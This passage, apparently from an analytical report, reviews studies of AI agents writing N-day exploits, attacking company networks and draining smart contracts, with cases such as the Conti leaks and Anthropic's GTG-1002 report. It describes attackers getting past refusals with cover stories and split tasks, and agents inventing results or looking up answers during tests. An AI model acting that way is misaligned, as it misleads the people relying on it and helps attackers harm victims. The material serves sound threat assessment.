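Anthropic's third set of tests, described in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), covered both steps for 18 recent patches to the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel. For Firefox, each model received the lines of code the patch changed, the name of the component, a severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the patch. For Windows, which has no public source code, each model received both versions of the compiled program, a reconstruction of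 the code, a list of differences, and Microsoft's short advisory. The models had no internet access, and the Windows flaws were newer than any of their training data.

The table shows how many flaws each of two tested models succeeded on at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest public model in the test.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine: crash | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
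| Firefox engine: running the attacker's code | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows: crash | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: full control from a limited account | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The two models were fairly similar in their ability to cause a crash, but one was much better at turning a crash into control. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had crashed the Firefox engine with only two of the 18 flaws. The Windows results also come closer than any earlier evidence to settling Rohlf's objection, because the model could not have memorized exploits for flaws that became public after its training, and it had no internet access to look them up.

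Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. The 18 Windows crashes took up to six hours and cost about $2,200. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each, which is more than two hundred times Fang's $8.80, though the task was far harder. The times are somewhat optimistic because Xiao and colleagues used the fastest of three attempts on each flaw and calculated the totals as if the model had worked on all the flaws at once.

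Whether these exploits would arrive before the patches depends on how quickly vendors release updates and owners install them. For the Firefox flaws, Mozilla released the repair to users a median of 19 days after publishing it in the source code. Windows Autopatch, one of Microsoft's faster services for company computers, takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues conclude that attackers could now produce exploits well within these delays, but this is a projection because they tested older patches.

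Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of them. Such ratings reflect how hard a flaw would be for a human expert to exploit. A company that uses them to decide what to patch first may therefore leave open some flaws that a model can exploit fairly easily.

### Who could get these results

Xiao and colleagues' tests do not quite show that a lone operator could do this "with no specialized expertise", as they write. Specialists built the software around the model, prepared the Windows reconstructions in advance and set up the test machines, which they configured to crash visibly when the model triggered the flaw. A beginner might manage some of this with a model's help, but the tests did not include any beginners.

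Xiao and colleagues had also switched off the public models' safeguards, the filters and training that make a model refuse requests to attack software. The results therefore show what the models can do without safeguards, which may be more than a paying customer could have got from them. Xiao and colleagues give no figures with the safeguards on, so their report doesn't show how much difference the safeguards make. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. Safeguards would then be one of the few things limiting what users could do with such a model.

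Anthropic benefits if its models look capable and if its caution over Mythos Preview looks justified. Outsiders provide some check on both. ExploitBench scored the attempts automatically and verified the transcripts Anthropic sent, although Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself. Lee also examined some of the exploits. For one flaw, Mythos Preview used a plan that he had once discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. He knew of no public account of it.

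Heelan independently reached similar results in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He gave agents a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, for which no public exploit existed. They solved most of his challenges in less than an hour each, and he published the code and raw data so that others could repeat the experiment. Because the flaw was a zero-day, the experiment did not test whether agents can turn a notice into an exploit, but it does confirm that they can write exploits without an existing one to copy.

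Forescout, a security company, found that half of the models it tested could produce working exploits on their own. In Fang's test two years earlier, only one model in ten could produce any. The two strongest models in Forescout's test were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Forescout sells protection against such attacks, and the two tests used different flaws, but the improvement is consistent with everyone else's results.

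### Why a negative number of days is misleading

Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, publishes a widely quoted average "time to exploit", the number of days from the release of a patch to attackers' first use of the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers used the flaw before the patch came out, so the series does not directly measure how long they need to turn a notice into an exploit.

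The average time from patch to exploitation falls below zero only if attackers used many of the flaws as zero-days, before there was a notice to work from. Suppose they exploit seven of ten flaws 20 days before the patch and the other three 30 days after it. The average is minus 5 days. If they instead exploit one of those three 20 days before the patch, the average drops to minus 10, although nobody has become any faster at exploiting a published flaw. The decline since 2018 may include faster exploitation of N-days, but the average alone cannot show how much.

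A count of N-days alone is more useful here. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis that Xiao and colleagues cite, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. Even this count doesn't show how long an exploit takes to write, because attackers may finish one and wait to use it. Xiao and colleagues give WannaCry as an example of how long it used to take to work backwards from a patch, but it is a poor example because EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used, was older than the patch.

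### What the agent still needs around it

Models now supply much of what Mu's analysts most lacked, the PoC and the way to trigger the flaw, at least for software whose source code is public. CVE-GENIE reached 51% without human help, which falls between what Dang's participants managed from the reports alone and what they managed with their own knowledge and a chatbot's help. The samples differ too much for a close comparison, but for a few dollars an agent can now do a good part of the work that used to take a trained analyst hours.

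Mu's analysts could usually rely on default settings when installing the software, but CVE-GENIE's agents often got stuck at this stage, and Liu's failed on services with several parts. An attacker has less need to solve this problem for the final attack, because the victim has already installed the program. But without a copy to practise on, the agent cannot see why an attempt failed, and most of these results depended on repeated attempts. When Ullah and colleagues did not let their agents try again after feedback, the agents succeeded on only five of the 15 easy flaws, instead of all 15.

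A real target may run a slightly different version of the software than the one tested in the laboratory, require a login, or block a suspicious visitor after the first failure. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may have only one chance to use an exploit, which is why buyers care about reliability. In a separate run of 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview crashed the Firefox engine every time with seven of the 18 flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so with one. With the other flaws, a model that succeeds on its third attempt in the laboratory might be detected after its first attempt on a real target.

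The tests also stop before the stage at which an attacker would profit. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits assume the attacker already has a limited account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would still have to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

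## Intrusion manuals and attacks on whole networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine. To get money out of a company, a criminal still has to reach other machines, find data the company cannot do without, steal or lock it, and persuade someone to pay. Intrusion manuals describe these steps. Outsiders can read one in full because somebody leaked the training documents of Conti, a ransomware group, in 2021.

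### What Conti taught its beginners

The Conti gang's core members maintained its ransomware, while outside hackers, known as affiliates, broke into companies and ran it there. On 5 August 2021 one affiliate posted the group's manuals on XSS, a Russian-language crime forum. The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021) reports that the manuals explained how to move from machine to machine inside a hacked company, gain greater control over its systems and copy out its data before encrypting the files. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, do much the same work up to the point of encryption.

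The group wrote the manuals for low-level affiliates with relatively little skill, whom it used as its first line of attack, according to Dark Reading's *Translated Ransomware Playbook Gives Rare Insight into Gang's Operation*. Dark Reading also reported that the person who leaked the manuals had received $1,500 for taking part in one attack, while groups like Conti claimed to be collecting millions.

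The manuals could be simple partly because their readers also received software. Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents* reports that the leak included Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that lets penetration testers control many compromised machines from one place. The playbook also relied on a separate Cobalt Strike manual, and Talos, Cisco's security research arm, translated the two together. Talos used native speakers because machine translations had garbled some passages and missed useful details. Someone with the complete files could therefore still have trouble following them without good Russian or a better translation.

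A manual like this probably stays useful longer than an exploit, because no single patch stops employees from leaving passwords in files or administrators from giving accounts more access than they need. The leak let defenders study Conti's methods, but seven months later The Intercept (2022) still called Conti the most successful ransomware gang in operation.

### The staff behind the manual

In February 2022 Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two days later somebody, probably a Ukrainian researcher, began publishing the group's internal chats, which covered almost two years. The chats show how much of the work was not covered by the manual and was done by other people. KELA's *Intelligence Report ContiLeaks* (2022) lists separate teams of hackers, programmers, testers, negotiators and IT support staff, among others. Some members researched targets from public sources,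 and others disguised the malware so that antivirus programs would miss it. A human resources department constantly interviewed applicants, according to Krebs on Security (2022).

Most employees earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month, which Conti paid in bitcoin on the 1st and the 15th. They worked five days a week in staggered shifts, which Krebs on Security says kept somebody available at all hours to fix technical problems or answer victims who wanted to negotiate. Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns* reports that the security firm Secureworks counted 81 people on the payroll, with an average salary of $1,800. Those salaries would total about $146,000 a month, before any larger shares for the leaders.

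The chats also show that the junior staff got into companies through initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell access to them, as Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us* explains. Conti had specialists who negotiated ransoms and closed deals, and other people who trained the negotiators.

Someone who downloaded the manual in August 2021 got instructions for only the middle of the job. They still had to buy or find a way into a company, keep the ransomware working, and get the victim to pay. A new affiliate who got stuck could presumably ask a colleague, as Collins's laser builders phoned a laboratory with a working laser. The organisation was also a weakness. In early 2022 the staff received a message saying that the boss had apparently decided to lie low and that there was not enough money for everyone's salaries. It asked them to take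 two or three months off.

### Why a chain is harder than a step

A reader who has to follow many instructions in a row will often fail, even if every instruction in the manual is good. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, the attempt succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 32 steps that each work 95% of the time, it succeeds about 19% of the time (0.95³²).

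Retries make the chain much more likely to succeed. If the attacker can retry each step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.9975³², or about 92%. An agent that reads its error messages and tries again can therefore be far more dangerous than one that is slightly better at each step but never retries.

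On a real network, the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, and defenders may react. If each attempt carries a 2% chance that a defender notices and ends the attack, the 92% falls to about 47%, even though the attacker is just as good at every step.

The calculation also leaves out the work of choosing the steps. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to order them or recover from their own errors. Conti's beginners had a manual and more experienced colleagues to help with this. Researchers have since tried to find out what an agent needs to do this work.

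### A layer that turns intentions into commands

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 imitation company networks of 22 to 50 machines each. They modelled some on reports of real attacks, such as the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau. The Equifax attackers entered two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one server they found passwords in plain text, which they used to reach the databases and copy customers' data. Each step was fairly ordinary, but the attackers had to complete the whole sequence to get anything worth stealing.

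The researchers first let language models attack the networks by typing commands directly. The best system combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions the team wrote with an expert's help. Given five attempts at each network, it reached at least one important machine or set of data in three of the 40.

Logs from the smaller set of networks, where the team compared several models, show why the models failed. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of what they tried was irrelevant to the goal, such as attacking services that could not be exploited. They also got many of the relevant steps wrong. When a model did get into a machine, it often controlled it by repeating the exploit, which was unreliable and became less reliable with each further machine. Every command's output also stayed in the model's working text, which made the plan hard to pick out. One command returned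 more than 30,000 characters of file names.

Singer and colleagues then put an intermediate layer between the model and the network. Instead of typing commands, the model chose among five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs written by experts carried them out. The layer also kept a record of what the agent had found and which routes were open. With the same model, this system, called Incalmo, succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, and in 28 of them it did so on all five attempts. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

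The Incalmo layer affected success more than the choice of model did. Each of ten models, some of them small and cheap, succeeded in six to nine of ten representative networks when using Incalmo. When the researchers replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ones, no model succeeded in any of the ten. In another test, a language model both planned and carried out the tasks on three networks, and it failed in all three.

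Incalmo resembles Conti's arrangement in this respect, with the model in place of the beginner and the expert programs in place of the gang's tools. It took its exploits from existing libraries, so it mostly tested whether a model can decide what to do next when other software carries out each step reliably. The figure of 37 also overstates how thoroughly it succeeded, because one important machine was enough for a network to count. It obtained everything of value in only nine networks. The networks had no defenders, and the same team designed both the networks and Incalmo.

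### Ten professionals and an agent on a university network

A live network is a harder test. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) got permission to test the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in use. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses for about ten hours. They then ran several existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS, on the same task. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others that can investigate several machines at once, and another component checks their findings.

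The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, outscoring nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. Serious weaknesses and technically difficult ones earned more points. The other version, which ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, outscored five of the ten.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that an agent can cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. But the $18 version ranked behind five of the professionals, and barely half of its findings were valid. The version that took second place cost $59 an hour, so at that level of skill the agent was hardly cheaper than a person.

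Incalmo did much worse on this network. It stalled during its first survey and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid sequence of tasks. They ran it on GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues could not test because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks, so the comparison is slightly unfair. Still, a planning layer that works on a few dozen machines can evidently fail on thousands. ARTEMIS, by contrast, could write new instructions for its helpers as it worked. Its design made no clear difference on single-machine puzzles, so its advantage seems to lie in organising a long search.

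Both ARTEMIS versions also made mistakes that a person would have avoided. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had responded normally, but the server had only returned the login page again. It also struggled with anything that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control certain Windows machines through a remote console, but ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the console and moved on. When the researchers gave it hints, it found this weakness and three others it had missed, which suggests it could carry out the attacks but did not recognise the opportunities.

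The agents' reliance on typed commands helped once. An old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and broke in.

This test involved finding ways in and did not require a complete attack. The strongest professionals often used one weakness to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report the weakness and look elsewhere. Everyone began with a student's account. The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results do not show how long an intruder could have continued before being blocked.

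### Thirty-two steps without a defender

Single puzzles are no longer a good test of the strongest agents. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had previously given people "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Novices and even fairly technical users almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Using two models from early 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human operator did little more than restart processes that had hung.

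The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a longer task in which an agent must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten runs.

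AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial control systems, in three of ten runs. The earlier version had never completed it. The Decoder has since reported that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, come close to finishing the 32-step attack.

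If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 30% of runs would require a success rate of about 96% on each step, and finishing 60% would require about 98%. A small improvement on each step can therefore double the number of completed attacks. The steps are probably not equally hard. If they were, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would have finished roughly one run in five, but it finished none of its ten. Ten runs are too few to rule out bad luck, but models seem to get stuck at particular points, where more attempts of the same kind don't help.

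Freely downloadable models show the same pattern. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over the whole attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. A full run cost an estimated $46, against about $85 for either Claude model. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but did not get as far. A low price doesn't help an attacker much if the model always stops before the valuable part. Still, AISI expects defenders to have only a short time before comparable skill is available without safeguards.

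The simulation is easier than attacking a real company. The agent starts with access to the network, which Conti's junior staff had to get from a broker. The network has no active defenders or security software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The agent can keep retrying until it uses up its text allowance. That makes the test closer to the 92% calculation than to the 47% one. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

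### One extortionist and seventeen organisations

There is some evidence from real campaigns, most of it from the companies whose models the attackers used. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The operation, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

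The criminal wrote a guide for Claude Code, as Conti had done for its affiliates. Claude Code consulted this file throughout the work. It contained preferred methods, advice on choosing targets and a false claim that the attacks were authorised security tests. Anthropic says that the guide only set preferences and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions. Claude helped to search for vulnerable systems, get into networks and disguise malicious programs, and it decided which data to take.

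Claude also did some of the work that Conti had hired specialists to do. It studied each victim's stolen financial records to suggest a ransom, then wrote a ransom note tailored to the organisation. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, though Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that some were higher. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files with ransomware.

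Anthropic concludes that one person with an AI system can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The number of victims supports this for the break-ins. But Anthropic does not report that any victim paid, so the case shows access and stolen data but no income. It also doesn't show what a beginner could do. The guide's author knew enough to describe methods for each stage, and someone without that knowledge might have given Claude a much worse guide.

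### An espionage campaign with human approval

Three months later Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a larger operation, GTG-1002, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude they worked for security firms running defensive tests.

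Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it, using stolen passwords, and making the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, about 3 or 4% of the total time.

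These percentages are a poor measure of how much the operation depended on people. Choosing a target takes a minute but determines everything that follows. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework that ran the campaign. The attackers used mostly free, publicly available penetration-testing tools, so their own programming went into connecting these to Claude and keeping track of each attack. Singer and colleagues had found that a connecting layer like this could make the difference between three networks and 37. A well-funded group had the skill to build one, and others could now copy the idea because Singer and colleagues have published their code, as have Lin and colleagues.

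The attackers also had to check everything Claude reported, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS had made a similar mistake with its supposed login. Such errors do more harm in a long chain of steps, because later steps may depend on a success that never happened.

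The refusals built into the models were only a partial barrier. In Lin's test, Claude Code and another agent refused to take part, but the same underlying models did not refuse when run through ARTEMIS. GTG-1002's operators got past the refusals with a cover story, though the volume of their activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days as it traced them and notified the affected organisations. The attackers had apparently already passed some of their access to other teams for longer-term use. That access may itself be a spy agency's goal, but a thief would still have to find a way to make money from it.

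## Smart contracts, where running the text moves the money

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep identical copies of. It can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out without anyone's approval, which removes most of the steps between breaking in and getting the money. If a flaw makes the program pay the wrong person, that person has the money once the payment goes through, though laundering it may be difficult.

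### How a program comes to hold money

Suppose a contract makes loans. A borrower sends it a request, called a transaction, with a deposit in one cryptocurrency. The program calculates the deposit's value and releases a loan in another cryptocurrency. Every computer on the network runs the same calculation and records the same result. A bank clerk might ask why a stranger's deposit had become a hundred times more valuable within a minute, but the program only applies the rule its developers wrote. Xiao, Killian and colleagues give the example of Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application. In November 2025 an attacker used an error in how it rounded numbers to withdraw over $120 million of other users' money.

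Much of what published exploit reports leave out is available for smart contracts. The program is public, and the network runs it at any hour for a small fee. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 past thefts from smart contracts and found readable source code for 79% of them. Anyone can still obtain the compiled program for the rest. An attacker can also copy the blockchain as it stood at a given moment and rehearse on the copy, which already has the right operating environment and settings, details that Mu's analysts had to guess. The same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result, so an attack that works on the copy should work on the real blockchain unless somebody else changes something first.

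A transaction takes effect completely or not at all. If its last step fails, the network cancels the earlier steps too, and the sender loses only the fee. This allows flash loans, in which a lender gives a stranger millions without collateral. If the borrower doesn't repay within the same transaction, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. A thief can therefore use a large amount of borrowed money in an attack.

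Developers often cannot repair a contract after releasing it. Only 153 of Huang's 541 cases were designed so that the code could be replaced. A flaw in any of the others stays open, but an attacker can profit from it only while the contract holds money. The public archive DeFiHackLabs has about 690 scripts that rerun past thefts on a copy of the blockchain. These scripts are ready to run, but they no longer earn anything because, according to Huang and colleagues, the contracts they attack have all been patched, abandoned or emptied. An agent would have to write a new script to make money.

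### Stealing from contracts that people had already robbed

In December 2025 Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test developed with Anthropic and MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. From the DeFiHackLabs archive, they took 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025, leaving out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. An agent received a contract's source code and some facts about it, such as what it held. It then had an hour to find the flaw and write a script that stole the money on a copy of the blockchain.

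Ten models tried to exploit each contract up to eight times. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The models could have read about many of these thefts in training, so the researchers separately examined the 34 contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. The models exploited 19 of these, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a later cutoff, alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after that date. The success rate was no lower on recent thefts, which suggests that memorization does not mainly explain the result.

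The dollar totals are less informative because two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 total roughly $370,000, or about $22,000 each. Xiao and colleagues found that the value of an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held and hardly at all on its code's complexity. Skill still made some difference. On the most valuable contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by using the same flaw against every pool of money it affected.

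The test conditions favored the agents. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and needed to gain only a tenth of one unit to succeed. A real thief could replace some of this money with flash loans, but would have to find lenders with enough money and write the borrowing and repayment into the attack. The agents were also told which contracts to attack, and each contract had a flaw that a human thief had already exploited. Xiao and colleagues claim too much when they say that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025, because the test gave the agents their targets and left out some kinds of theft.

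Later models did better. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues reported results on 12 contracts whose thefts became public after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of any model they tested. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. This rate is hard to interpret because the sums vary so much that one more success can add millions. The 12 successes are better evidence of progress, although the agents again had up to eight attempts at each contract.

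### What a search for new flaws earns

Because a thief does not know in advance which contracts have a flaw, Xiao and colleagues ran a second experiment, with agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 9.4 million contracts released on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept only tokens that had published source code, trades in September and at least $1,000 available for trading, which left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Each agent examined each contract once, and the researchers tested the exploits only in simulation.

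Both agents found two flaws that could be used to steal money. One contract had a function that was meant to estimate a user's reward, but calling it also increased the user's balance. Exploiting this flaw could have yielded about $2,500. The other contract let anyone claim certain fees if a token's creator had not named a recipient. That flaw accounts for the remaining $1,200 or so of the total.

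For GPT-5, the cheaper model, the accounts were as follows.

| | Whole search | Per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at $1.22 per contract | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Simulated takings | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

The cost per exploit is *c*/*p*, as in the first section. Here *c*, the cost of examining one contract, is $1.22, and *p*, the chance of finding an exploit, is 2 in 2,849, so each exploit cost about $1,738. On average, the agent took $1.30 from each contract it examined, for a profit of about eight cents per contract.

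Xiao and colleagues conclude that profitable, fully automated theft is technically feasible, but the experiment only barely supports this. The $218 doesn't cover the time of the people who built the agent and chose the filters, or the cost of laundering the money. A thief also couldn't earn another $218 by running the same search the next day, because the two flaws would be used up. Finding more would take new contracts, another blockchain, a better model or some luck.

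The result also depends heavily on timing. In June, when more people were trading the first token, its flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000, raising the profit to about $16,700. If someone else had emptied that contract first, the search would have lost about $2,300.

Costs are likely to fall. Across four generations of Claude models, released within about six months, the text a model had to process per successful exploit fell by roughly two-thirds. If the whole search cost two-thirds less and found the same two flaws, the profit would be about $2,500. A better model might also find flaws that GPT-5 missed.

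### EVMbench and its critics

In February 2026 OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. Human auditors had reported the flaws, mostly in public auditing competitions. At its release EVMbench had 120 flaws from 40 audits, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on exploitation. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists 117 flaws and gives that model's score as 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier.

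Agents were much worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The best model found 45.6% of the flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that hints about a flaw's location raised the exploitation rate from 63% to 96%. EVMbench concludes that finding flaws was the main obstacle.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that the best models had probably seen the audit reports in training, since most dated from 2024 and 2025, and that cutting off internet access during the test could not prevent this. Its researchers also checked part of the newer material and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that cannot be exploited. One of these depended on getting a huge number by subtracting more than a balance held, which was possible in older versions of Solidity, the language used for most of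 these contracts. The contract used a newer version, which cancels the transaction instead.

OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing AI tools, but anyone can check the four cases against the code. These cases probably affect the detection scores more than the exploitation scores, since an agent can get credit for reporting a flaw that doesn't exist but can't use it to take money.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) posed a more serious challenge in March with *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They first repeated the original exploitation tasks, which covered 24 flaws. Their best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 61.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored at most 49.7%, well below OpenAI's figure for that model. The researchers ran most agents only once and reached the models through an intermediary, so chance or the intermediary may explain some of the difference.

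They then collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, too late for any model to have learned about them in training. Five agents each had six hours per incident to carry out an exploit, and none of the 110 pairings of agent and incident produced a profit. Yet in a separate detection test on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 13 of the 20 flaws (65%) that the researchers could grade. Peng and colleagues concluded that exploiting a flaw can be harder than finding it, contrary to the original EVMbench study.

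The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. They also struggled to put loans, permissions and trades in the right order, and some gave up after several transactions failed. Singer and colleagues saw similar failures when models attacked company networks without a planning layer.

### Why the tests disagree

Weak models cannot explain the zero in Peng's test, which included Opus 4.6. The older Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. The tests differed in how much of the work the researchers did beforehand. In SCONE-bench, the agents started with plenty of money, received the relevant facts with the code, and had a tool that found the best route for exchanging one currency for another. They were scored on the best of up to eight attempts. Peng's agents had to gather information from a copy of a blockchain,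 obtain the tokens they needed, and finish with a net profit. EVMbench used a small, newly created blockchain, sometimes with stand-ins for the real contracts around the target.

Hints made a large difference too. In June 2026 Huang and colleagues tested agents on 200 past thefts, telling them the type of flaw and the function that contained it. The agents also had a tool that ran each exploit and reported its profit. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, reproduced an average of 43.7% of the real thief's profit. It took $57.4 million in simulation, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed on all 22 of Peng's incidents, reproduced 37.4% and 20.2%.

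Some of these thefts may have been in the models' training data. Huang and colleagues treat everything from 2025 onwards as later than that data, but Anthropic puts the latest cutoff among the tested models at January 2026. Still, exploitation scores were only two to six percentage points lower on the newer cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is free to download, scored 36.6% at a cost of $0.37 per case. As in the Firefox and Windows tests, the researchers had switched off the commercial models' safeguards where they could.

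*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, gives the clearest evidence of how test design affects results. The firm tested a GPT-5.4 agent on 20 past thefts from the Ethereum blockchain. In each one, the thief had distorted a price that a contract relied on, usually with borrowed money. The firm told the agent only what type of flaw to look for. The agent succeeded in 10 cases, but the firm found that it had looked up later transactions, including the original theft, and used them as a guide. When the firm blocked access to that information, the agent succeeded in two.

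The testers then gave the agent written guidance drawn from the same 20 incidents, and it succeeded in 14. Even in the failed runs, it identified the flaw but lacked the judgement to profit from it. In one case it repeatedly found the right attack, estimated that the returns would be too small, and gave up. When the testers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often.

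Practitioners' manuals often leave out this kind of judgement, and writing it down helped a great deal here. But the guidance came from the answers, so the 70% success rate shows roughly the most such a text could add. It doesn't show how well the agent would exploit a flaw nobody had analysed.

The table summarizes the five tests.

| Test | Help the agent received | Measure of success | Best result |
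|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, recent thefts | Source code, background facts, a million tokens | Gain of at least 0.1 token | 13 of 20 |
| EVMbench | A small blockchain built for the task | Share of funds drained | 71.0% |
| 22 thefts from 2026 | A copy of the real blockchain | Net profit | 0 of 22 |
| 20 price manipulations | A copy, and the type of flaw | Profit over $100 | 2 of 20 without guidance |
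| CyberChainBench | A copy, the type of flaw and its location | Share of the thief's profit | 43.7% |

The two lowest results are compatible, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten would fail on 22 incidents in a row about 10% of the time. Those two results are the best guide to what an agent from early 2026 could do without much preparation by its user. The higher figures show what an agent could do when somebody had already found the target and supplied money or hints. Mythos Preview has not been run on Peng's test, so its 12 successes don't show how it would do without such help.

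### Evidence of real thefts

Two thefts in April 2026 took a total of almost $600 million, and investigators suspect groups linked to North Korea. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thinks the attackers used AI to choose targets and design exploits, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*. The number of thefts from such applications also reached a record that month, almost double March's figure.

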